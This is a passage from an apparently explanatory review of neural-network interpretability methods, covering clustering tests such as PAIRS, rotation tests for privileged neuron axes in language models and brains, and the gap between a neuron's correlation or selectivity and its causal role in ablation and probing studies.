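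Carroll and colleagues trained networks with values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of weights. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 inputs at about 2,200 moments in training, and analysed all the predictions together. Each point in their plot is one network at one moment. The axes are combinations of outputs rather than neurons, so the plot can't show whether any neuron specialised. Networks with a small M moved straight towards the memorised solution, and those with a large M moved towards ridge regression. Networks with values in between moved first towards ridge regression and then towards the memorised solution.

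This plot shows only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and Carroll and colleagues warn in an appendix that random diffusion also produces turning points. They trust theirs only because a separate measurement agrees. On inputs with new hidden weights, the error of the intermediate networks fell and then rose, with its lowest point at about the time of the turn, as one would expect if they had learned the general method and later lost it. Calculating that error doesn't involve principal components, so an artefact of the projection can't explain the agreement. It also helps that the networks all started from identical weights and differed only in M, because an artefact of smoothness alone should have bent all the paths in much the same way.

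The exact shape of the curves still depended on an arbitrary choice of checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues saved many more checkpoints early in training than late, and the curves looked fairly different when they used only evenly spaced ones. But we could also be too suspicious of the curves. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that when a process develops in stages, the turn tends to line up with the midpoint of that development, but describes the proof as unfinished.

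### Testing for groups of neurons

In other plots, each point is a neuron. Its coordinates might be its loadings on the first few components, or its average responses to several kinds of input. The points can appear to form separate groups even when the layer has no distinct types of neuron, because random points also clump together and many clustering algorithms will divide any cloud into as many groups as the user requests. The groups are evidence of distinct types only if they are tighter than those in surrogate data, which consists of artificial neurons that share some statistics with the real ones but come from a single continuous cloud.

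Neuroscientists have a test for this called PAIRS, short for Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity. In *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* (2017), the researchers treated each neuron's loadings as an arrow from the origin and measured its angle to the most similar arrows. They then compared the median angle with the medians from 10,000 simulated data sets, in which the arrows came from a Gaussian distribution, the standard bell curve. Neurons of a few distinct types should have close neighbours, and so smaller angles. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) turns the comparison into an index:

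PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

An index of 0 means no more clustering than in the simulated data, and an index near 1 means very tight clusters. The index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for 2,380 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in choice, so neighbouring cells were separated by about a third of the angle expected by chance. The researchers used this result to check other evidence that the cells fall into categories.

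PAIRS can indicate clustering when neurons form a single elongated cloud. Suppose each neuron has two Gaussian coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Half of the neurons will lie within 6 degrees of the long axis, compared with 45 degrees of any given axis in a round cloud. The angles between neighbours are therefore small, although there is only one group. Principal components normally have unequal variances, so unless the researchers rescaled them, some of the clustering in the orbitofrontal data may come from this effect.

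A later version, ePAIRS, gives the simulated neurons the same spread in each direction as the real ones. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) applies it to neurons in two regions of the cortex. It measures each neuron's median angle to its three nearest neighbours, and compares these angles with those in data simulated from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the neurons' response profiles. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) combines ePAIRS with a simpler check on pairs of activity patterns. The neurons' angles should spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees if neurons mix the two patterns at random, but cluster near 0 and 90 degrees if each neuron carries only one pattern.

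A significant ePAIRS result shows that the neurons don't form one Gaussian cloud centred on zero. They could belong to distinct types, or most might have one strong preference and several weak ones, with every gradation in between. ReLU activations add a complication in artificial networks because they are never negative, so the neurons' average responses all point into the same corner of the space and the angles between them are small. Anyone who applies the test to a ReLU layer should subtract the average response profile first.

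Brain recordings give mixed evidence on whether tuning is usually discrete or continuous. Kobak and colleagues analysed four data sets from monkeys and rats, of 214 to 956 neurons each, and a clustering algorithm found a single cluster in every one. This agrees with the continuum Bayones and colleagues describe in a touch area. But two of the four data sets came from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, the same region in which the 2019 analysis found categories. The result may therefore depend on the task, species or method as much as on the region.

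More recent work goes beyond a choice between clusters and no clusters. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) measures how far neurons' selectivity for colour, shape and their combination departs from random mixing, using a second model with "minimal" selectivity to set the scale. This is more informative than rejecting one null hypothesis, because it also specifies an alternative. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports elements of both categorical and continuous organisation. Its results come from brain scans, which average over very large numbers of neurons, so they are weak evidence about single cells.

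Two popular plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, make visible groups even harder to interpret. They are designed to keep neighbouring points together and largely do not preserve longer distances, so they can split a continuous cloud into separate groups. The result also depends on settings the user chooses, such as how many neighbours to consider. Principal component analysis has no such settings, so *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* (2023) used it to track the phase of a neural rhythm.

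### A robot's "self"

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) shows how important these comparisons are. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 150 ReLU neurons to control a simulated four-legged robot. It learned to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in a repeating cycle. They reasoned that only the body is common to all the tasks, so whatever stays stable in the network as the tasks change may represent the body. They call this a minimal "self" and do not suggest that the robot is conscious.

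To find it, they ran successive versions of the network on the same set of robot states and measured the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. They linked two neurons if their correlation was at least 0.7 in absolute value, and treated each connected set of neurons as a subnetwork. They defined the largest subnetwork as the "self" and all the other neurons together as the "task" subnetwork. They then matched the neurons of each version one-to-one with those of the next and gave each pair a persistence score. This score averages the similarity of the two neurons' activations and the similarity of their correlations with the rest of the layer.

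Across ten runs, the "self" neurons changed an average of 16.9 percentage points less than the others at each switch of task. There were about 80 of them in the first layer and 30 in the second. In eight runs that trained only walking, the largest group stayed small, and in the first layer it was hardly more persistent than the rest. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found the same separation between "self" and "task" neurons in a six-legged robot, a robotic arm and networks of various sizes. The separation also held over a broad middle range of correlation thresholds, although they used 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.9 for the arm. These controls make it unlikely that the result comes from long training alone, or from chance in one run or the choice of one threshold.

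The study has no surrogate data, however, and both steps of the analysis could produce a "self" from a continuous cloud of neurons. Every layer has a largest group, and the linking rule can form long chains, since two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third may be uncorrelated with each other. The persistence score is probably higher for large groups, because a neuron with 79 near-copies will have many good matches in the next version of the network, while an unusual neuron may have only one. The large group could score well because one shared signal persists, even if individual neurons swap places within it.

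Some difference between the largest group and the rest is therefore expected, but Jhunjhunwala and colleagues mainly test whether the difference is greater than zero. They report a p-value of about 10^−5956, calculated by treating 916 task switches from ten runs as independent. They acknowledge that the switches are not fully independent and describe the p-value as a measure of consistency. A better test would generate artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the real neurons, both within and between successive networks. It would then put them through the same linking, matching and scoring, and check whether the real difference exceeds the artificial one.

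The walking-only runs are a useful comparison, but may not be a fair one. The researchers built the set of robot states by pooling episodes from the networks under study, and they do not say whether the walking-only networks were tested on states from all three behaviours. This could matter because a mixture of behaviours can create a large group of linked neurons that would be absent from walking data, even in the same network. Suppose two neurons fluctuate independently within each behaviour, with variance 1, but both average +2 during walking and −2 during hopping. On an equal mixture of the two behaviours, each neuron has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8 and they count as linked, whereas on walking states alone their correlation is zero.

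Jhunjhunwala and colleagues went beyond correlations by intervening on the network as it learned a new behaviour. Freezing the incoming weights of "self" neurons harmed performance less than freezing those of equally many "task" neurons, with a median difference of 1.6 per cent over 594 matched pairs. This is not very surprising, because freezing neurons that hardly change anyway should do little harm. Resetting "self" neurons did more harm than resetting "task" neurons, which is better evidence that the network depends on them. But the median difference was only 0.6 per cent, and it had the same direction in 91 per cent of resampled data sets. A rank-based analysis gave stronger support for both results, at over 99 per cent. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen groups of the same size for either experiment, so we can't tell whether the "self" neurons are unusually important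 or the "task" neurons unusually unimportant.

None of these experiments tests whether the stable neurons represent the body. The three tasks also share a simulator, an input and output format, and similar penalties for jerky or wasteful movement, and a stable group could reflect any of these. An experiment could test this by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the body, for example by lengthening a leg. If the group represents the body, it should then change more than the rest of the network.

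## Tests of whether the neuron axes are special

Rotating a layer's axes does not change its principal component scores, so a plot of those scores cannot show whether the neurons are better axes than any others. Testing this requires a measure that does change under rotation. Researchers usually measure how closely single neurons match single dimensions of something else, such as the neurons of another network, and check whether randomly rotated axes match just as well.

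### How the rotation test works

As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues describe it in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), the test compares a source layer with a target. The target can be a layer of another network, a set of brain recordings or a list of labels for the inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the source and the target on the same inputs, and set some of those inputs aside.
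2. For each dimension of the target, find the one source neuron whose activity correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on the remaining inputs.
3. Measure the correlation within each pair on the inputs set aside, and average over the target's dimensions.
4. Rotate the source's activations at random, then repeat the matching and the scoring.

The held-out inputs matter because the best of several hundred neurons will correlate with almost anything by chance on the inputs used to choose it. The rotation changes every axis but keeps all distances between activation vectors the same. Researchers can also rotate the axes part of the way by using a fractional power Q^α of the rotation matrix Q. At α = 0 the axes are still the neurons, and at α = 1 they are fully random.

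Suppose we test the two-neuron layer from earlier against another network that has one neuron for feature a and one for feature b. The specialised layer matches it perfectly and scores 1. In the layer rotated by 45 degrees, the best match for a has a correlation of 0.89 and the best match for b only 0.45, so the score falls to 0.67.

Random rotation should leave the score unchanged if the neuron axes are arbitrary, and no rotation should improve it if they are fully special. Testing the second prediction requires a third score, from the best rotation that gradient descent can find on the training inputs. Axes that score better than random rotations but worse than the best one are partly special, which de Varda and colleagues call "partially canonical".

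Two networks can pass the test even if their neurons mix features. If both contained the neurons (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, they would match perfectly, and rotating one network would lower the score. A comparison between networks therefore tests whether the same axes recur, but testing whether those axes correspond to something a person can interpret requires a comparison with labels.

### Twelve language models

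De Varda and colleagues applied the test to 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. They measured the residual stream, so a "neuron" here is one of its coordinates. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on these coordinates, so there is less reason to expect special axes here than among the neurons inside each layer, which other researchers use to trace circuits. They left out the first token of each text because its extreme values had inflated the results.

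On 627 sentences, the average match between one reference model and the others was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after full rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the native basis scored higher in all 12 comparisons. A model of the same design trained from another seed matched the reference better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by a similar amount.

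The rotated score is high because each target unit is matched to the best of hundreds of axes, and any strong signal the models share will appear on many of them. Most of the agreement between models therefore remains after rotation. Using the native axes raises the score by about 8 per cent, a small but very consistent effect.

The researchers also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The target dimensions were voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scan measures. Rotation reduced the average correlation by about 17 per cent in one experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by about 27 per cent in the other, from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. Noise in the scans limited how high any score could go. A voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in the first experiment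 and 0.13 in the second. The second experiment's result became marginal when the researchers required matched pairs to correlate positively, which they attribute to one unusual model.

To test for interpretable content, they used labels for well-formed word endings, grammatical sentences and correct category membership, along with people's ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities. Rotating the axes lowered their match with every kind of label, with drops ranging from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for sensory ratings. The drop appeared in all 12 models for grammar but only 9 for emotion. So the native axes are somewhat better aligned with these features than random axes.

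The native axes are also far from the best available. The best rotation beat them for every model and every target, and a single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. I think this is weak evidence of a better coordinate system hidden in the network, because a rotation that works for all the tasks is probably fairly easy to find. The tasks contain only 23 target dimensions, and the smallest GPT-2 has 768 axes, so a rotation needs to point only 23 of them in useful directions.

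 The result shows that the directions for these features do not conflict much, and that most of them do not lie along single units.

The gap is smaller in the brain comparison. Across all voxels in the language regions, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The native axes were about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gave a similar figure.

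De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear regressions that predict each feature from the activations. In every model, the regression weights were concentrated on fewer units in the native basis than after random rotation. The researchers describe this as the model reading a feature from a small subset of its units, but the model's later layers may weight those units differently from the regression.

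To see when the neuron axes become special, one study compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in training seed and data order, at 29 points in training. Before training, the advantage of native over rotated axes averaged 0.003 across five model sizes, too little to distinguish from zero. It had reached 0.014 by the end, with the largest increase late in training, so most of the effect is learned.

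### Vision, hearing and the brain

The matching procedure comes from research on the senses. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across people, across artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. They report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. The full study appeared in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of sensory cortex and vision networks came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. One explanation they offer is that a language model must reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning, which favours mixed responses.

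*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share many dimensions of visual activity, but that most of these become visible only after a separate rotation for each person. Without these rotations, only about the first ten showed a shared layout. This result conflicts less with the previous finding than it seems to, because the study lined up brains by anatomical position. Two people could have voxels with the same tuning in different places, and a test that searches for the best match would find them. The paper also notes that its anatomical alignment may have been imperfect.

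The idea of rotating a network gradually comes from *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023). The paper contrasted a "convergent basis hypothesis", that separately trained networks arrive at similar neurons, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they share only a geometry. Image networks trained from different seeds, with different designs or on different data sets matched better in their native bases, and the match declined steadily with rotation.

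Their paper also shows that simple best-match scores favour wide layers. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the two sets, and network Z has six neurons that copy all of them. Every neuron in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching prevents this by giving all neurons within a network equal weight. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3 to distribute, and each neuron in Z must receive exactly 1/6. The three copies of X can receive only half of the total weight, so X and Z score 0.5. De Varda and colleagues used best matches, but rotation does not change a layer's width, so this problem affects their native and rotated scores alike.

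*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested whether a network could work with other axes. The researchers took an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, rotated the values entering a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. The later layers could not learn to undo the rotation. They should have been able to if the axes were arbitrary. Rotating successive layers caused damage similar to that from replacing them with untrained ones.

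Yet separately trained networks did not converge on one set of neurons. The researchers paired the neurons of two networks one-to-one as closely as possible, and the similarity between them hardly changed as the networks were made up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. The orientation of a layer therefore matters, but many orientations work.

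This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's result because the two papers use different baselines. Neurons in trained networks can match one another better than rotated axes do and still match less well than neurons in untrained networks. Untrained neurons may match well only because they compute simple functions of the same input. A claim that training makes neurons converge therefore needs a comparison with both untrained networks and rotated axes.

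Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, changed the axes during training. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that either increased or decreased one layer's match to a reference network. The networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained to avoid it, whichever layer the objective targeted, and the difference grew in deeper layers. However, the matching measure also responds to the geometry of the whole population of neurons, so the networks trained to avoid the reference may have done worse because they had to avoid its useful geometry, not just its axes. A control that pushed the geometry away to the same extent while leaving the axes free could separate the two effects.

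### Where special axes come from

An elementwise nonlinearity is one source of special axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this by making the nonlinearity act along axes other than the standard coordinates. The activations lined up with the nonlinearity's axes, so being a standard coordinate evidently does not make an axis special. The activations also aligned slightly with the standard axes, but the paper suggests this could be a coincidence.

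But nonlinearities cannot be the whole explanation, since the residual stream has none. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found something similar in image networks. They used a layer's activations to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, kept only the units with the largest regression weights, and fitted the regression again. If a few specialised units account for most of the predictive power, a small subset should predict well, and rotating the activations should make small subsets predict worse.

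In some transformers, whose layer outputs pass through no nonlinearity, small subsets of native units predicted brain activity better than equally small subsets of randomly rotated axes. In some cases they did as well as the same share of principal components, which are constructed to concentrate variance. Specialisation also depended on training, since one transformer design showed more of it when trained on image captions or unlabelled images than when trained to classify photographs. The result is only suggestive because the scans came from one person, and a few coordinates with very large activations might account for some of the effect.

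Both papers suggest the optimiser as a possible cause. In a layer without elementwise operations, plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the starting weights simply rotates all of training with them. Adam, a very common optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinate system. De Varda and colleagues add that a residual coordinate may get its tuning from a few neurons that feed strongly into it. Neither paper tests these explanations by changing the optimiser.

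### A task with a known structure

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which features the neurons should represent. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by building the structure into the data. Each input had 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identified the cluster, with number c close to 1 for cluster c and the others close to 0. The correct output was a function, such as a sine, of one of the next 25 numbers, with a different number for each cluster. The last ten were irrelevant. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on these inputs and outputs, without separate cluster labels.

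For a neuron with incoming weights w, they measured alignment with cluster c as

S_c = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / ‖w‖

where μ_c is the direction that identifies the cluster and v_c is the direction that determines the output within it. The neuron's alignment score is its highest S_c. A score of 0.9, their threshold for specialisation, means that 81 per cent of the squared weight lies on two of the 60 inputs.

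They measured firing separately. If E_r is the neuron's average squared activation on inputs from cluster r, its exclusivity score is

M = E_c / (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_25)

where c is the cluster with which it aligns. A neuron that fires equally for all clusters scores 0.04, and one that fires only for its own scores 1.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Aligned with one cluster (% of active) | Average exclusivity of aligned neurons | Aligned neurons with exclusivity above 0.5 (%) |
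|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 |

GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity, and a neuron counted as aligned only if both sets of weights aligned with the same cluster. The active neurons are those that account for 99.9 per cent of total importance, calculated from the sizes of their incoming and outgoing weights. The percentages can be misleading because the networks use very different numbers of neurons. The ReLU network has the smallest share of aligned neurons but the largest number, roughly 610 compared with about 335 for GELU.

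Abedsoltan and colleagues checked whether this much alignment could arise by chance. They randomised the direction of each neuron's weights separately within the cluster-identifying inputs and the output-determining inputs, keeping the total weight on each group the same. Almost no neuron then reached 0.9, and none of 5,000 randomisations matched the trained percentage for any network. The amount of weight on each group therefore doesn't explain the alignment. Unlike the rotation test, this test destroys the layer's geometry, because each neuron gets its own random directions.

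Alignment did not guarantee exclusive firing. More than half of the aligned GELU neurons had at least half of their squared activation on other clusters. For example, a ReLU neuron whose only weight is on v_c has the maximum alignment score of 1. But the corresponding input varies in the same way in every cluster, so the neuron fires equally for all of them and its exclusivity is 0.04. To fire mainly for its own cluster, it also needs enough weight on μ_c, and typically a negative offset that keeps it from firing for the others.

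The link between the two scores also varied with the task. In a second experiment, with 50 clusters and directions at arbitrary angles to the input axes, 22 per cent of active ReLU neurons were aligned, and 99.5 per cent of those fired mainly for their own cluster. Only 69 per cent of aligned SwiGLU neurons did so. Since neurons specialised even with directions at arbitrary angles, the specialisation is unlikely to depend on features lying along single inputs. Each result comes from three training runs on one data set.

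A single low-dimensional description of the whole data set would miss this organisation. Within a cluster the output depends on one direction, but that direction changes from cluster to cluster, so across the data the output depends on 25. Principal component analysis of the inputs would be particularly unhelpful because the components that separate the clusters would come last. The inputs that identify the cluster have a variance of only about 0.05, while the output-determining and irrelevant inputs all have variance 1.

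Abedsoltan and colleagues similarly compared networks with a method that learns one set of important directions for all the data. With one or two clusters, the method predicted about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, it lost much of its advantage over a method that learns no features, while the networks predicted better than both. The method improved substantially when the researchers grouped inputs by which neurons contributed to a trained network's output and fitted it separately to each group, so the hidden layer had evidently learned the clusters.

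### From a set of axes to one neuron

A positive rotation test supports the claim that the native axes match the target better than random ones on average, but it provides little evidence about any particular neuron. The difference of 0.021 between language models could mean that every unit matches slightly better than a random axis, or that one unit in ten matches better by 0.21 and the rest do not differ. A researcher who wants to call one unit special would need to compare its match with the best matches from rotated axes and correct for the number of units examined.

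Even then, the claim would only be about tuning, since the dog neuron with no outgoing weights could perfectly match a dog neuron in another network. Abedsoltan and colleagues exclude such neurons by taking outgoing weights into account, but their ReLU network still averages about 24 aligned neurons per cluster, so any one of them may be redundant.

The rotation test also cannot show why a particular neuron acquired its tuning, because reordering the neurons leaves the score unchanged. Two networks can match perfectly even if a feature is on neuron 12 in one and neuron 400 in the other, but explaining selection requires showing why it was neuron 12. For a simplified version of their task with very small starting weights, Abedsoltan and colleagues proved from the equations of training that the cluster each neuron aligns with early in training depends only on the direction of its starting weights.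 The alignment scores of a finished network could not have revealed this.

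## Correlations between a neuron's activity and the network's output

Ranking neurons by how closely their activity follows the network's answer, or the class of the input, can be a badly wrong guide to which neurons produce the answer, even in a network with two hidden neurons. Researchers often rank neurons this way and assume that the ones at the top produce the answer.

The network computes exclusive-or, which means that its output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

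h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₁ fixed at 0 | y with h₂ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The average of h₁ is 1 and the average of y is 0.5, so their covariance over the four inputs is [(−1)(−0.5) + 0 + 0 + (1)(−0.5)]/4 = 0, and their correlation is also zero. But if we read outputs above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, fixing h₁ at zero means every output is read as 0, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Fixing h₁ at its average instead lowers accuracy to 75 per cent, so the size of the effect depends on the replacement value. The other neuron, h₂, has a correlation of −0.58 with the output, but fixing it at zero lowers accuracy only to 75 per cent.

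We can add a neuron h₃ in a later layer that copies y and, like the dog neuron, has no outgoing weight. Its correlation with the output is 1, but removing it does not change the output.

The reason is easiest to see when the output is a weighted sum of neurons, y = Σ_j w_j h_j. Then

cov(h_i, y) = w_i var(h_i) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j cov(h_i, h_j)

The first term comes from the neuron's own influence on the output, and the second from other neurons whose activity rises and falls with its own. For h₁ the two terms are 1 × 0.5 and −2 × 0.25, which cancel. For h₃ the first term is zero because h₃ has a weight of zero, so its whole correlation with the output comes from h₁ and h₂.

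So a correlation can mislead when a neuron carries information that the network does not use, as h₃ does, or when the effects of several neurons cancel or combine, as with h₁ and h₂. It can also mislead when features tend to appear together in the inputs. If cows in the photographs usually stand on grass, a neuron that detects grass will correlate with the answer "cow", even if only a separate cow detector contributes to that answer.

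A more general measure of association solves only part of the problem. Mutual information measures any statistical relationship, not just a linear one, and h₁ would get the highest possible score because y is 1 exactly when h₁ is 1. But h₃ would get the same score. The input x₁ would score zero, since it is equally often 0 and 1 whatever the answer is, even though fixing x₁ at zero makes the network output x₂, which is right half the time.

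### Selective neurons in image networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective neurons matter more than others in real networks. They used a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the test error rose, and compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity index.

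In the digit network, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the index's bias towards units that favour a single class. They suggested that selective units might even harm a network, which experiments could test by changing selectivity during training. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), written for a general audience, reports that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

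A few months later Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, seemed to find the opposite. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

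The two studies measured different outcomes. If each of the 365 classes has equally many test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but it did more damage to the worst-hit class. This second relationship was weak. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, give the correlation as about −0.22, with the minus sign meaning that more selective units cause larger losses. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

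This explanation works well for networks with hundreds of classes, but less well for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. With only ten classes, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which would be easy to notice. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, may explain part of the difference. Morcos and colleagues normally trained their convolutional networks with it, and found that it made units less selective. Zhou and colleagues did most of their analysis on an AlexNet without it, and when they added it, removing single units did less damage to individual classes.

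Damage to the worst-hit class can also overstate a unit's specialisation, because even a unit whose removal changes a few answers at random has a worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random, zeroing one of the new axes and rotating back. This rotation test compares the effects of removing units and random axes, rather than their tuning. Removing a random axis did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a real unit did, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the class-specific damage.

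They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's selectivity for each class. On two networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with well under 1 per cent for random guessing. Selectivity therefore predicts which class a unit affects much better than it predicts how much the unit matters.

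Later studies had mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one that confirmed the original result for single units, but found selectivity beneficial when units were removed cumulatively. Redundancy between units could explain the difference. In another study, Ukita found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. Many classes share orientation as a feature, so removing these units should reduce overall accuracy.

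*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) compared how active neurons were, how selective they were, and how far the damage from removing them was concentrated in one class. The researchers trained one network on each of three sets of small images, plotted the neurons by their activity with UMAP, and coloured the plots by each measure. The colourings highlighted different areas. The neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on it, and removing some neurons improved accuracy. The researchers concluded that no single measure describes a neuron's role. This is probably right, but they compared the plots by eye and took the activity in each plot from a single image.

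### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing units with removing them in four image networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity (the difference between a unit's average response to the class and to other classes) and overall activity, with the same number of units in each cell. They trained a probe on each cell's units, then set those units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

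Probes did best on the most selective cells, whether the units in them responded more or less to the class than to other images. Removal mattered mainly for the cell that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, removing that cell lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The junco, a small bird, dropped by at most 60 places in any layer. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, the damage was spread across more cells.

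Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak relationships because they looked at selectivity alone, and so mixed very active units with nearly silent ones. They also suggest that *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* obscured the pattern by plotting all layers together, since activity and selectivity differ between layers.

Part of their result follows from how they removed units. Zeroing a unit with activation a and outgoing weight w changes the input to the next neuron by −wa, so it has little effect on images where the unit is already almost inactive. A unit that responds to everything except juncos is inactive on pictures of juncos. That inactivity might count as evidence of a junco in the network's computation, but zeroing the unit on a picture of a junco could not reveal this. The experiment therefore shows that the network does not need these units to be active on the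 class, but not that it does not use them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) made a similar comparison in a language model, and separated the probe from the model's behaviour more directly. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When the researchers removed features that aligned with the probe but that the model did not appear to use, the probe's reading shifted by 0.24 in relative terms. When they removed features that both the probe and the model used, the reading shifted by only 0.05, but the model's behaviour changed much more. The effect on behaviour grew until they had removed about 96 of these shared features, then shrank because the lowest-ranked ones had the opposite effect.

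*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing the single direction a probe uses often leaves the same information elsewhere in the activations, where a newly trained probe can still find it. So a model that performs as well after such a removal may still use the information. When the researchers erased the whole subspace that carried the information, so that no linear probe could recover it, they found that the model's performance depended on it. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the removal to check that the information is gone before concluding that a model does not use it.

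### Disagreement between measures of selectivity

*Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four common measures of selectivity on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first was an index of the same form as the class selectivity index, with a threshold that required a unit to respond roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other images. The second, d-prime, measures the difference between average responses relative to the spread of the responses. The other two were significance tests.

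The index classed up to 20 per cent of individual units as face-selective in some layers, while the other three measures classed at most 3 per cent. When Lado and Dobs treated each convolutional filter as one unit, d-prime classed the most as selective, up to 35 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of thresholds, since a stricter cut-off would shrink any of the lists. But the measures also ranked filters differently. The index came closest to the ranking by the effect of removing each filter, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29.

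Lado and Dobs then took 96 filters chosen by each measure and trained classifiers to recognise individual faces from their activity. The classifiers did about equally well with all four sets. The researchers treat this as a sign that each measure captures information relevant to the task, but this is another probe result, so it doesn't show that the network uses those filters to recognise faces. From the middle layers onwards, the measures agreed more in a trained network than in an untrained one, so results from untrained networks probably depend even more on the choice of measure.

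### Language models

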